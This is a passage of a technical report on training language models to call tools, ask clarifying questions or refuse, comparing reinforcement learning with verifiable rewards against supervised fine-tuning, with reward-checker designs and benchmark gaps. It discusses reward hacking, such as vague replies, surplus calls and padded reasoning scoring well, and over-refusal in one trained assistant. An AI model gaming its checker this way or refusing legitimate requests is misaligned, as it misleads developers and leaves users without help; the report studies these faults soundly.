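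In practice, groups are small, which weakens GRPO further for rare actions. When $p$ is 0.01, the chance that eight responses are all wrong is $0.99^8$, or 92%, so only about 8% of groups contain a right response. In this two-way example, a group with one right response gives a push of 0.33 and a group with all wrong responses gives none. The model therefore gets occasional large pushes that average about 0.026 per group, roughly a quarter of the large-group figure. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) likewise treats the arcsine objective as an ideal that small groups approximate with noise.

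If $p$ is zero, no group contains a correct response, so the push is always zero. Davis and Recht argue that no refinement of the algorithm can solve this problem if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer. Mroueh proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the success rate settles above its starting value, provided that the starting value is greater than zero.

Xu and Wang's results fit this account. They compared their model after SFT with the same model after further training by RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. On 1,024 new puzzles, success on the first attempt rose from 35.8% to 56.6%, but the share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. The further training mainly made the model much more reliable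 at puzzles it could already solve sometimes.

The running example, in which the model asks for the city 25% of the time, is therefore a good case for RLVR, because about 90% of groups of eight would contain both questions and calls. RLVR would suit a model poorly if call-heavy data had taught it always to make a call. Kovalenko and Redchych's fine-tuned models, which never asked which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant, might have produced no successful rollouts to learn from. SFT does not depend on the model happening to ask the question, because the reference question is already in the data.

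### Making rare responses appear

The simplest remedy is a larger group. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right response is 8% with eight rollouts, 15% with 16, and 47% with 64. Guo and colleagues used 16. Lambert notes in the RLHF Book that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group. But generating 64 responses to find a useful one takes a lot of compute, and most requests do not need so many.

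Returning to a request also gives the model more chances to succeed at it. Qian and colleagues sampled only four responses at a time but went through their data 15 times, so the model made 60 attempts per request. Even if the probability of success stayed at 1% per attempt, there would be a 45% chance of at least one success. Training on similar requests could raise that probability between passes.

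Another option is to sample at a higher *temperature*, the number the software divides the logits by before it picks a token. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, and one below 1 makes them less likely. In the two-way example, a temperature of 1.5 raises an action's probability from 1% to 4.5%, and 31% of groups of eight would then contain that action. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability to 0.14%, and about 1% of groups would contain the action.

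The drawback is that the temperature applies to every token, not just the one that determines whether the model asks or calls. A slightly wrong token can break a JSON call or send the reasoning off course. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1 but lowered it to 0.7 in the second because higher values led to incoherent text at that stage. Qian and colleagues chose 1 to encourage exploration.

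Developers can also change how much weight each request receives. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested schemes that favour requests the model mostly fails. One scheme has a push of $1-p$, the same as SFT, and gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1 rather than 0. On arithmetic puzzles that the untrained model solved about 2.5% of the time, this scheme reached about 80%, against 74% for GRPO. On two mathematics datasets where SFT had already raised the model's success rate to 30% or 40%, the weighting made no notable difference.

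Penalising an all-wrong group does not identify the right response. The probability the model takes from calls to New York may go to calls to London, or to a needless refusal, instead of to asking a question. Making calls less likely would be sure to make questions more likely only if those were the model's only two options. SFT does identify the right response, and many developers run it first to make that response common enough to appear in the rollouts.

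### Choosing which requests to train on

A developer can filter out groups that carry no signal. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Xu and Wang found most effective, discards uniform groups and samples more until the batch contains enough mixed ones. It reached 66.0% on the new puzzles, compared with 56.6% for RLOO after the same number of steps. The DAPO run also used twice the learning rate and a different clipping rule, so filtering may not account for the whole improvement.

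Feng and colleagues designed a filter for tool calls. With partial credit, a group's average reward no longer determines its variance, so their filter uses both, along with how the average has changed over earlier passes through the data. It discards requests that the model has mastered and those on which the model scores badly with little variation, either within the group or over time. Hard requests with some variation keep their full weight, and some of the intermediate ones count for half. A second part of the method shifts the reward over time from the format of the response to the tool and parameter names, and then to the parameter values.

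They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues had used. The overall BFCL score was 56.96% without the method and 60.25% with it. The gain was largest in conversations with several turns, where the score rose from 13.25% to 18.50%. On requests where no tool fitted, correct behaviour rose from 75.87% to 78.44%.

The filter didn't help when Feng and colleagues applied it from the start of training, as the model's BFCL score was 47.34%, about the same as the untrained model's 47.68%. Early in training, the model often got the response format wrong and scored badly on almost everything, so the filter removed most of the data before the model could learn from it. They therefore wait until the average reward has stabilised before applying the filter. The same problem could affect a model that almost never asks clarifying questions. It would score badly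 on underspecified requests, so a filter of this kind would remove the examples that the developer added to teach it to ask.

In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that fixed thresholds become outdated as the model improves. They score each request's difficulty as 1 minus a running average of its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pass through the data uses the requests within 0.3 of the current average difficulty, plus the hardest 30% of the requests above that band. The selection moves toward harder requests as the model gets better.

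With the same reward function, this schedule scored 62.87% on BFCL, against 59.62% for training on all the data every time. On API-Bank, a test built around longer dialogues, it scored 72.19%, against 66.67%. Leaving out the hard requests lowered accuracy most on the highest of API-Bank's three levels, where the model has to plan several steps. Accuracy there fell from 62.60% to 43.51%.

This is good evidence that scheduling helps a model learn to make calls, but weaker evidence that it helps a model learn to ask or refuse. The *MATCH* experiments updated the model only on requests that needed a tool call. Correct behaviour when no tool fitted still rose from 77.27% to 80.39% with the schedule. Neither *MATCH* nor *ToolSample* reports how often the trained model asked for a missing value.

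Good scheduling also depends on knowing how hard each request is, which takes many samples to estimate when successes are rare. Liu and colleagues set the initial difficulty scores by running the untrained model 128 times on every request. For 4,000 requests, this takes 512,000 rollouts, while training takes at most 240,000, with four rollouts per request and 15 passes. When they started every request at the same score instead, API-Bank accuracy was about four points lower, at 68.17%.

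### What RLVR costs compared with SFT

In one pass through the data, SFT processes each prompt and its reference answer once. For each prompt, RLVR generates several responses, scores them, and then trains on all of them. Generation is slow because the model can't produce a token until it has produced the one before it.

A rough example shows how much more computation RLVR takes than SFT. The prompt has 500 tokens, the reference call has 20, and in RLVR the model writes 150 tokens of reasoning before each of its own 20-token calls. Processing or generating a token counts as one unit of computation. Training on a token counts as three, since the backward pass that computes the weight changes takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. SFT trains on 520 tokens, for 1,560 units. GRPO with eight rollouts processes the prompt once, generates 1,360 tokens, and trains on eight sequences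 of 670 tokens, for about 17,900 units, or 11 times as much. The KL penalty requires running the reference model on the same sequences, which brings the total to about 15 times. Uniform groups further increase the computation needed for learning. If 60.7% of groups are uniform, as in Xu and Wang, a developer would have to generate about 20 rollouts to get one useful group of eight.

In these studies, RLVR trained on more responses per example than SFT did. Kovalenko and Redchych's SFT made two passes over about 21,000 examples, or roughly 42,000 responses. Qian and colleagues had 4,000 examples but trained on 240,000 rollouts, and Feng and colleagues generated 480,000, with eight rollouts per request. These numbers are small compared with those in mathematics. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, their model without SFT, by sampling 512 responses in each of 10,400 steps, or about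 5.3 million responses, and allowed each to run to tens of thousands of tokens.

For a small model and short responses, the computation is manageable. Xu and Wang ran all their reinforcement learning on a single H100 data-centre chip. RLOO took 5.7 hours for 100 steps without the calculator and 9.2 hours with it. Filtering saved time overall, even though it discarded groups. DAPO reached 66.0% in 6.3 hours, while RLOO reached only 60.7% after 16.2 hours.

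RLVR usually uses much more computation than SFT when both train on the same examples. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the RLVR model learned from 60 of its own responses to each of the 4,000 examples, while the SFT model was trained to reproduce one reference answer for each. Some of RLVR's advantage in such comparisons may come from the extra computation.

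## The checker and the behaviour it rewards

The extra computation in RLVR helps only if the checker gives better responses higher scores. Whoever writes the checker has to decide how to score an almost correct call, and how a short program should judge a question or refusal written in prose. These decisions affect how carefully the model fills in arguments and how readily it calls a tool.

### Three scores for one wrong currency

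The April 2026 AWS tutorial includes the training request "Convert 50 EUR to USD". The reference answer is a call to `currency_convert` with an amount of 50, EUR as the source currency and USD as the target. Suppose the model makes the same call but enters GBP as the target.

Zhang and colleagues' checker would give this response 0. It gives 1 only if the response contains reasoning and a call in the required format, and the tool name and every argument match the reference. The arguments can be in any order because the checker compares parsed data rather than text.

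The checker in the AWS tutorial would give the response 0.5. It gives 1.0 for the right tool with the right arguments, 0.5 for the right tool with any argument wrong or for only some of the right tools, and 0 for the wrong tool.

Qian and colleagues give credit for each part of the call. Their score is

$$R = F + 6\,\frac{S}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S = \frac{|N \cap \hat N|}{|N \cup \hat N|} + \sum_{j}\frac{|K_j \cap \hat K_j|}{|K_j \cup \hat K_j|} + \sum_j V_j$$

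$F$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. $N$ and $\hat N$ are the sets of tool names in the reference and the response. The program pairs each reference call $j$ with a call in the response to maximize $S$. $K_j$ and $\hat K_j$ are the parameter names in the two calls, and $V_j$ is the number of parameters with the right value. $S_{\max}$, the highest possible $S$, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the total number of parameters in those calls.

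The example earns one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names and two out of three for the values. $S$ is therefore 4 and $S_{\max}$ is 5, so $R = 1 + 6 \times 4/5 - 3 = 2.8$, on a scale from −3 to 4. The table applies the published rules to other responses to the same request.

| Response to "Convert 50 EUR to USD" | Zhang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
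| Correct call | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Target currency wrong | 0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Amount left out | 0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| All three values wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Three calls, converting to USD, GBP and CAD | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| "Which currency?" | 0 | −3 | 0 |

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so the position of the intermediate scores between the worst and the best matters, but the difference in scale doesn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qian and colleagues' score of 2.8 for a call with the wrong currency becomes 0.83, while Zhang and colleagues' checker gives the same call 0.

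The response with three calls shows a gap in the graded formula. $N$ and $\hat N$ are sets, so repeating a tool name doesn't change them, and $S_{\max}$ depends only on the reference. A model could therefore call the tool with several currencies and get full marks as long as one was right. The extra calls would be harmless if the tool converted currency, but not if it made payments.

All three checkers compare argument values exactly. If the reference city is "San Francisco", a call with "San Francisco, CA" loses marks even though the weather service might return the same forecast. In AWS's example, a model chose the right statistics tool and the right numbers but earned 0.5 because it passed the list of numbers as a single string.

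### A fault in the AWS code

The code that AWS prints for comparing calls goes wrong when a request needs the same tool twice. Suppose the user wants the weather in both San Francisco and New York, so the reference answer contains two calls to the weather tool. In simplified form, the comparison works like this:

```python
perfect = True
for p in predicted:
    for r in reference:
        if p["name"] == r["name"] and p["arguments"] != r["arguments"]:
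            perfect = False
score = 1.0 if perfect else 0.5
```

The loops compare every predicted call with every reference call to the same tool. A response with both correct calls therefore receives only 0.5, because the San Francisco call differs from the New York reference and `perfect` becomes false. An incomplete answer that covers only San Francisco also receives 0.5, as does a call about Paris. No response to this request can receive 1.0. If all eight rollouts call only the weather tool, they receive the same reward and the group provides no training signal.

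The code also makes the opposite mistake. If the reference contains one call and the model makes that call twice, every comparison succeeds and the response earns 1.0.

AWS shows only the core of its function, and the tutorial's example requests each need a single call, so the fault may not have affected AWS's own training. If the code is reused for requests that need several calls, it should pair each predicted call with a different reference call and check that no calls are left over.

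### When the right reply contains no call

A good question can be worded in many ways, so most of these checkers look only at whether the response contains a call. Hao and colleagues give any free-text reply a reward of 1 if the reference has no call and the reply follows the required reasoning format. AWS likewise checks whether the model avoided calling a tool, and gives a reward of 0 if it made a call when it should have asked a question.

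If the user writes "Get the weather" and the model follows the required format, Hao and colleagues' rule gives "Which city?" a reward of 1. It gives the same reward to "Sorry, I can't look up the weather", which is false, "Weather can be unpredictable", which is evasive, and "It's 18 degrees and sunny", which is made up. The checker discourages the model from calling the tool with an invented city, but it doesn't discourage the model from inventing a forecast.

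A checker like this can still teach a model to ask questions if the model already tends to ask when it doesn't call a tool. In the running example, the policy's rollouts contain about five times as many questions as other replies without a call, so questions receive most of the reinforcement. But a model that tends to refuse when it is unsure would learn to refuse more often. In both cases, the training data might label a question as the right reply, but that label would not affect the score.

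Other checkers don't reward these replies. Zhang and colleagues require a call in every response, so a question or a refusal in prose always earns 0. Liu and colleagues, in *MATCH*, exclude examples with a direct reply from reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues use separate tags for calls and replies, so their format check can detect whether the model chose the right one. Their formula for the call is undefined when neither the reference nor the response contains a call, because the first term becomes 0/0. Developers who implement it must choose a value, which affects how strongly the model learns to refrain from calling tools.

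### Better ways to check a question

One solution is to make the model state its decision in a form that a program can read. A small tutorial on financial tool calling by WalkingLabs stores `no_call` as the reference answer for requests that should not lead to a call. The checker can then score the decision with the same code it uses for tool names.

A single `no_call` label still doesn't distinguish questions from refusals, but a developer could define more labels. For "Get the weather", the reference could be `ask_user` with "city" as the missing parameter. For a hotel booking without a booking tool, it could be `refuse` with "no suitable tool" as the reason. A program could check these labels and details exactly, but it would not check the message to the user, so a model could output `ask_user` and then write something useless.

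A second language model can read the message and score it, though strictly speaking the reward is then no longer verifiable. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* describes using a judge model with a detailed rubric as the reward function. Such a judge could accept "Which city?" and "Where are you?" but reject an evasion. It has to read every reply that the program can't score, which takes a lot of compute when training produces hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Its mistakes also become part of the reward.

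*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) combined rules with a small classifier to check the wording of an assistant for financial advisers. The rules caught forbidden statements such as guaranteed returns, and the classifier was meant to catch subtler ones. A violation subtracted 10 points, more than a response could earn from everything else. Even so, the trained model told an adviser that a client who had withdrawn $500,000 might be losing confidence in the market, an unsupported remark that the check did not catch.

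Liu then trained the model further on pairs of better and worse replies chosen by compliance officers. At first this led to an over-refusal rate of 8%. Liu reduced the rate to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs in which the helpful reply was better than the cautious one, and by keeping the model closer to its previous version.

A *simulated user* lets the checker score a question by its result. A second model plays the user and is given the missing city, but reveals it only if the assistant asks. The checker then scores the final call. Asking "Which city?" leads to a correct call and replying "Weather can be unpredictable" doesn't, so the checker never has to assess the wording of the question. A needless question could also lead to a correct call, so the checker has to deduct some reward for extra turns. The simulated user must also withhold the city until asked, because otherwise training wouldn't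 reward the assistant for asking.

This approach works less well for refusals. If no tool can book a hotel, no answer from the user will change that, and the model should still make no call. The developer still needs a label or a judge to distinguish a clear refusal from an evasion.

### Checking the final state

For a long task, matching each call against a reference is impractical because there are often many ways to reach the same result. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) checks the result instead. Its tasks run in simulated environments, such as a shop's order system, and a reference solution takes 69 tool calls on average. The checker records the environment's data before and after the conversation and compares the changes with those the reference solution made.

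The reward for the final state is

$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{M}{C + U}$$

where $C$ is the number of required changes, $M$ is the number that the model made correctly, and $U$ is a penalty for unintended changes. An unintended change to one field adds 1 to $U$, and adding or deleting a whole record adds the number of fields in it. The full reward is $0.9\,R_{\text{goal}}$ plus up to 0.1 for a valid format.

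Suppose the user wants to change Alice's address and cancel her order, each of which changes one field. Doing both gives an $R_{\text{goal}}$ of 2/2, or 1. Doing only one gives 0.5. If the model does both but also changes Bob's address, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If it does both but also deletes Bob's record of ten fields, the score is 2/12, or 0.17. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score, and the model can look up as much information as it needs.

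Looking things up doesn't change the environment, so this checker can't verify whether the model handled "Get weather for San Francisco" correctly. The formula also requires at least one intended change. A justified refusal changes nothing, so it needs a separate rule, and a rule that rewards an unchanged environment would reward an evasion too. The final state doesn't show whether the model asked for confirmation before acting, so a model that was meant to issue a refund would get full marks even if it did so without asking. Fei and colleagues warn that reaching the right state doesn't establish that an action was authorised or safe.

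Training with this reward, after SFT, raised their 4-billion-parameter model from 85.33% to 91.17% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations. They did not train a model with a different reward, so the gain doesn't show that checking the state works better than matching calls. On BFCL conversations with a missing parameter, the same model fell from 27.0% to 26.0%, and their 9-billion-parameter model fell from 23.5% to 22.5%. These changes are small, but an improvement would have been surprising, since every reinforcement learning task stated the full goal at the start and the model never had to ask for anything.

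A checker that runs tools also depends on an accurate environment. Liu scored arguments by running calls against a copy of the company's systems. When somebody renamed a field in the real system, the checker gave every response an accuracy of zero for two days.

### How rewards set the readiness to call

The rewards also determine how sure a model should be that a request is complete before making a call. The derivation below is original to this report and simplifies the problem.

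When users make requests like "Convert 50 EUR to dollars", most mean US dollars and the model should make the call, but some mean Canadian or Australian dollars and the model should ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is complete, given everything the model can tell from it. Let $v$ be the expected reward for making a call when the request is complete, which is below 1 if the model sometimes gets the arguments wrong.

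Assume that the model can only call or ask, that a justified question earns 1, and that the wrong choice earns 0 either way. Calling then has an expected reward of $pv$, and asking has an expected reward of $1-p$. Calling is better when

$$pv > 1 - p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+v}$$

Suppose the model gets all the arguments right in 40% of its calls on complete requests, and otherwise chooses the right tool but makes a mistake in one argument out of three.

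| Scoring | $v$ | Call when $p$ is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Half credit for a wrong argument | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Graded score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.90 | 0.53 |

If $p$ is 0.65, the model does better by asking under all-or-nothing scoring and by calling under the other two schemes. All-or-nothing scoring favours asking when the model is bad at filling in arguments, even if the request is probably complete. As the model gets better at arguments, $v$ approaches 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5 under every scheme.

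The effect could be large early in training, when a model may barely distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones. AWS aimed for a training set with 60% calls, 25% questions and 15% refusals. If a reply without a call earns 1 whenever the reference has none, a model that never calls averages 0.40, more than the 0.35 that AWS's untrained model averaged on its test set. With the argument accuracy assumed above, a model that always calls the right tool would average 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with half credit. Half credit therefore makes always calling slightly better than never calling.

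A developer can also change the threshold directly. If a justified question earns $a$ and an unjustified call costs $c$, calling is better when

$$p > \frac{a+c}{a+c+v}$$

The threshold for calling rises from 0.59 to 0.74 with half credit, a reward of 1 for a justified question and a penalty of 1 for an unjustified call. Zhang and colleagues' checker gives no reward for questions and no penalty for unjustified calls, so the threshold is 0 and the model should always call.

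The derivation assumes that training finds the policy with the highest expected reward. GRPO gives some requests more weight than others, which shifts the exact thresholds. Training may also end before the model gets near the best policy. The derivation therefore shows which way a reward pushes the model, but not how often a trained model will ask.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Experiments have given conflicting results about which kind of reward works better. The table gives overall BFCL accuracy in percent. Scores are comparable only within a row because the researchers used different models, training data and parts of the benchmark.

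| Study | Model | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 84.82 | 83.74 (format); 82.58 (format and tool name) |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 36.72 | 46.20 |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 51.40 | 52.98 |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 35.95 | 44.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 53.91 | 57.73 (parts added); 59.62 (parts gated) |

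Part of the disagreement comes from what earned partial credit. Zhang and colleagues gave 0.2 for the right format and, in one version, another 0.2 for the right tool name, so a call with one wrong argument earned no more than a call with every argument wrong. Qian and colleagues also graded the arguments, where a model may have more to learn. In a separate comparison on API-Bank, Liu and colleagues' model scored 64.15% when they rewarded only the tool name, 69.51% when they added the parameter names and 72.19% when they added the values.

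The tests also differed. Zhang and colleagues' average covers only single-turn requests that need a call, whereas the other two include longer conversations and requests where no tool fits. This difference matters for Qian and colleagues' smallest model. Its accuracy on one standard set of calls was almost the same with graded scoring (77.96%) as with all-or-nothing scoring (76.44%), but when no tool fitted, it correctly made no call 56.44% of the time with graded scoring and 12.24% with all-or-nothing scoring. For the Llama model, graded scoring raised the accuracy of its calls from 52.00% to 74.38% but hardly changed how often it made no call when no tool fitted.

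The result for the smallest model is the opposite of what the threshold derivation suggests, which is that all-or-nothing scoring should make a model more reluctant to call. One possible reason is that a small model rarely gets a whole call right. All-or-nothing scoring then produces many uniform groups, and training may stop far from the best policy. Hao and colleagues also used all-or-nothing scoring, but with 16 rollouts per request, which makes uniform groups rarer.

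Liu and colleagues object to adding up the parts of the score because a call to the wrong tool can still earn points for its arguments. Suppose the model also has a `transfer_money` tool that takes an amount and two currencies. Under Qian and colleagues' published formula, answering "Convert 50 EUR to USD" with a call to `transfer_money` would lose only the point for the tool name. It would score 2.8, the same as a conversion into the wrong currency.

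Liu and colleagues therefore gate the parts, so that each one earns reward only if the parts before it are right. The right tool name earns 0.4, the right set of parameter names another 0.3, and the right values the last 0.3. The conversion into GBP would earn 0.7, and the transfer would earn 0, apart from a small reward for format. In their comparison on the same data, gating the parts scored 1.89 percentage points higher than adding them on BFCL and 2.35 points higher on API-Bank. The exact weights mattered less. With their schedule for selecting requests, seven weightings scored between 69.32% and 72.50% on API-Bank, and adding the parts scored 65.33%.

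Liu gets a similar effect by multiplying three numbers to get the correctness score: whether every tool name exists, what share of the required tools the model called, and how accurate the arguments were. If any of these is zero, the score is zero. On 500 questions from financial advisers, the model trained with the multiplied score made tool-use errors on 15% of requests, compared with 22% when the parts were added and 21% with all-or-nothing scoring. The benchmark is private and comes from one company, so this is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues' result.

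Together, these experiments favour giving partial credit for the arguments but no credit for a call to the wrong tool. All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable for a model that often gets the whole call right. None of the comparisons separately measured whether the reward made the model better at asking for a missing value.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developer did not intend. If an unintended kind of response happens to score well in the rollouts, training makes it more common, even if the model does not understand the checker or plan to exploit it.

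Several of the gaps described above would allow it. A model could avoid questions by replying vaguely, make several calls to cover an argument it is unsure of, or earn points for the arguments of a call to the wrong tool. Liu and colleagues' gates prevent the last of these but not the second, because their rules don't penalise surplus calls.

Zhang and colleagues blame reward hacking for their poor results with partial credit. They suggest that the model learned to get the format and tool name right, but not the whole call. GRPO's relative scoring could encourage this. Suppose seven responses earn 0.2 for their format and one earns 0.4 because it also names the right tool, but all eight calls have wrong arguments. The best response has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct response would have if the other seven earned 0, so GRPO reinforces the partly correct call just as strongly.

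That push could also be useful, because a model has to choose the right tool before it can get the whole call right. Zhang and colleagues report lower accuracy with partial credit, which fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Counting the calls with the right name but wrong arguments under each reward would test that explanation more directly.

Qian and colleagues provide a clearer example of a reward that increased the behaviour it measured but harmed the decisions it was meant to improve. They added up to one point for longer reasoning, with the full point at 512 tokens. The reasoning got longer, but the smallest model's BFCL score fell from 46.20% to 33.23%. On requests where no tool fitted, it correctly made no call only 4.52% of the time, down from 56.44%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about four points overall, and the Llama model gained about one.

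The weight given to an easy part of the reward, such as format, also matters. When Qian and colleagues reduced the range of the correctness score from 6 points to 2 and left format worth 1 point, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 39.47%, while the other two models lost less than two percentage points each. Starting with more weight on format and gradually shifting it to correctness worked better, and the two larger models scored slightly higher than they had with the original reward. An abrupt switch after 30 steps lowered the scores of all three models.

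Developers can't detect these problems from a rising training reward, because the reward comes from the same checker that the model may be exploiting. They need to test the model on new requests with a different checker, and count calls, questions and refusals separately. They also need to read some of the replies, since a vague answer and a useful question can earn the same reward.

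## How the choice to call, ask or refuse is measured

A benchmark is also a checker, and it can have the same gaps as one used in training. Most of the results so far come from BFCL. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for evaluating tool calls. BFCL tests calls in detail, but it provides much less information about whether a model asks or refuses when it should.

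### Calls and non-calls in BFCL

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the single-turn call categories: one tool and one call, several tools with one right choice, several calls, and several calls with several tools to choose from. The scoring program parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form in which spacing doesn't matter, and compares it with the reference. According to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), the comparison covers the tool names, the parameters and their types.

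The *irrelevance* category contains requests that no available tool fits. A model passes if it makes no call, whether it explains why no tool applies or, as *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) notes, responds in some other way. The category has 1,124 of the 5,106 items in version 4 of the benchmark, by the count in EvalScope's *bfcl v4*.

When no available tool suits the request, a model passes if its output contains no call that can be parsed. An honest refusal, a pointless question, a made-up answer and a garbled call all pass, so a model that can't write valid calls can still score well. A separate *relevance* category contains requests that do have a suitable tool, and a model passes by making a relevant call, even if the arguments are wrong. Together the two categories give a rough idea of over-calling and under-calling, but they use different requests and tools.

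Greenstein and colleagues examined the errors of three fine-tuned models on 240 irrelevance items. Each model made between 6 and 17 errors, and every error was a call to a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas. Ross and colleagues consider the category too easy because the tools often have little to do with the request.

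### Telling questions, refusals and made-up answers apart

*When2Call* separates the replies that BFCL treats alike. Each of its 3,652 test questions comes with four written responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a question to the user, and a statement that the model can't help. The correct response is a tool call in 1,295 cases, a question to the user in 1,062, and a refusal in 1,295. In the main version of the test, Ross and colleagues score the four responses without having the model write anything. They compute the log-probability the model assigns to each one, divide it by the response's length in bytes, and count the response with the highest result as the model's choice.

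This method is fast and gives the same result every time, but it measures the model's preference among four given texts, which can differ from what the model would write. Suppose the request is "Get the weather", and the options include "Which city?", with a log-probability of −3.3, and a call for New York, with −6.0 (the figures are invented). The question is more probable as a whole, but it is 11 bytes long and the call is 67, so the call scores higher per byte (−0.09 against −0.30). Neither comparison shows how often the model would make a call, because it could call for many other cities or word the question in many other ways.

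Ross and colleagues also built a version, using only 300 of the questions, in which the model writes freely and GPT-4-Turbo sorts the reply into one of the four classes. A small model they had trained on pairs of right and wrong responses scored an F1 of 51.0 on the multiple-choice version and 64.3 on this one (F1 combines missed and mistaken choices for each class). They recommend the free-response version for any model that has learned how to reply without a call, which includes the models in most comparisons of SFT and RLVR. Because only SFT trains the model toward particular wordings, the fixed wordings in the multiple-choice version could affect the two methods' scores differently.

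For 258 of the questions, the model has no tools. Ross and colleagues define the *tool hallucination rate* as the share of these questions on which the model still chooses to call one. The rate was 67% for Llama 3.1 8B and 21% for Qwen 2.5 7B, two openly available models from 2024.

A good score on BFCL's irrelevance category didn't predict a good score on *When2Call*. Of the eight openly available models that Ross and colleagues compared, xLAM 7B had the highest irrelevance score, 79.8%, and the lowest *When2Call* accuracy, 42.7%. The xLAM and Qwen models often avoided a wrong call but chose the wrong text response, while the Llama models mostly erred by calling tools too often. The two kinds of model need different training data, but a developer couldn't tell them apart from BFCL's pass-or-fail score.

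In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) test only tool hallucination. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has 296 tools, each with a request that no other tool can serve. In one condition they remove every tool and ask, for example, for the current time in Park Forest Village. In the other they supply a distractor, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather. A second language model judges whether the reply invents a tool or misuses the distractor.

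On SimpleToolHalluBench, with no tools available, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 62.5% of requests and Qwen2.5 7B on 34.8%. *When2Call* ranked the two models in the same order, although here the models wrote their own replies. The distractor raised the rates to 99.7% and 54.7%. But SimpleToolHalluBench has no requests for which calling a tool is correct, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A training method that lowers the hallucination rate may simply have made the model call tools less often.

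Neither benchmark measures unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool to measure them. Its easy tasks include multiplying 235 by 48, and its hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented people and events. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced both necessary and unnecessary calls. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reducing the average by one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

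Whether a call is necessary also depends on the model, because a stronger one can do more without tools. Sun and colleagues ran each model without tools and labeled a call as necessary on the tasks it failed, then used the labels to analyze the models' internal states. With labels made this way, two models trained from the same starting point could need different reference answers.

### The turn that BFCL does not score

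BFCL also has 800 multi-turn conversations set in simulated environments, such as a stockbroker's system or a car's controls. They are divided into four categories of 200. In two categories, the model has everything it needs, though one of these adds a large amount of irrelevant text. In the *missing parameter* category, the user leaves out a required value on one turn. In the *missing function* category, the host software withholds a required tool for one turn. Under BFCL's task definition, the model should reply on that turn with a question or other prose. The next turn supplies what was missing.

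*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scoring program skips the turn on which the model should ask for missing information. On most turns, the program compares the state of the environment with the state that the reference calls produce. If the reference has a call on a turn and the model makes none, the whole conversation fails. The reference has no calls on the turn with missing information, so the program moves on without checking what the model did.

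In one conversation, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the stock. The user's next message names Apple. A model that asks which stock and then places the order passes. GPT-5.4, instructed not to ask questions, tried to buy a stock called "PROM", which the simulated broker rejected. It then placed the right order and also passed. A model that asked again before placing the order would fail, because the user's messages are scripted and nobody would answer. Four models guessed Apple and bought the shares immediately, but failed because they made no call on the next turn, where the reference has the order.

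BFCL's maintainers added a check of this turn on October 31, 2024, and removed it eight days later, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performed correctly once it had the missing information. That is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show whether the model asked for the information. The gain that Hao and colleagues reported after SFT on conversations with a missing parameter may therefore come from better performance on the other turns.

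In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) independently found the same gap. They sorted each model's replies into calls, questions, refusals and requests for confirmation, using key phrases to recognise the last three. Their measure, *gold action recall*, is the share of conversations in which the expected kind of reply appears on at least one turn. They expect a question when a parameter is missing and a refusal when a function is missing. If the official score required the expected reply, accuracy could never exceed recall.

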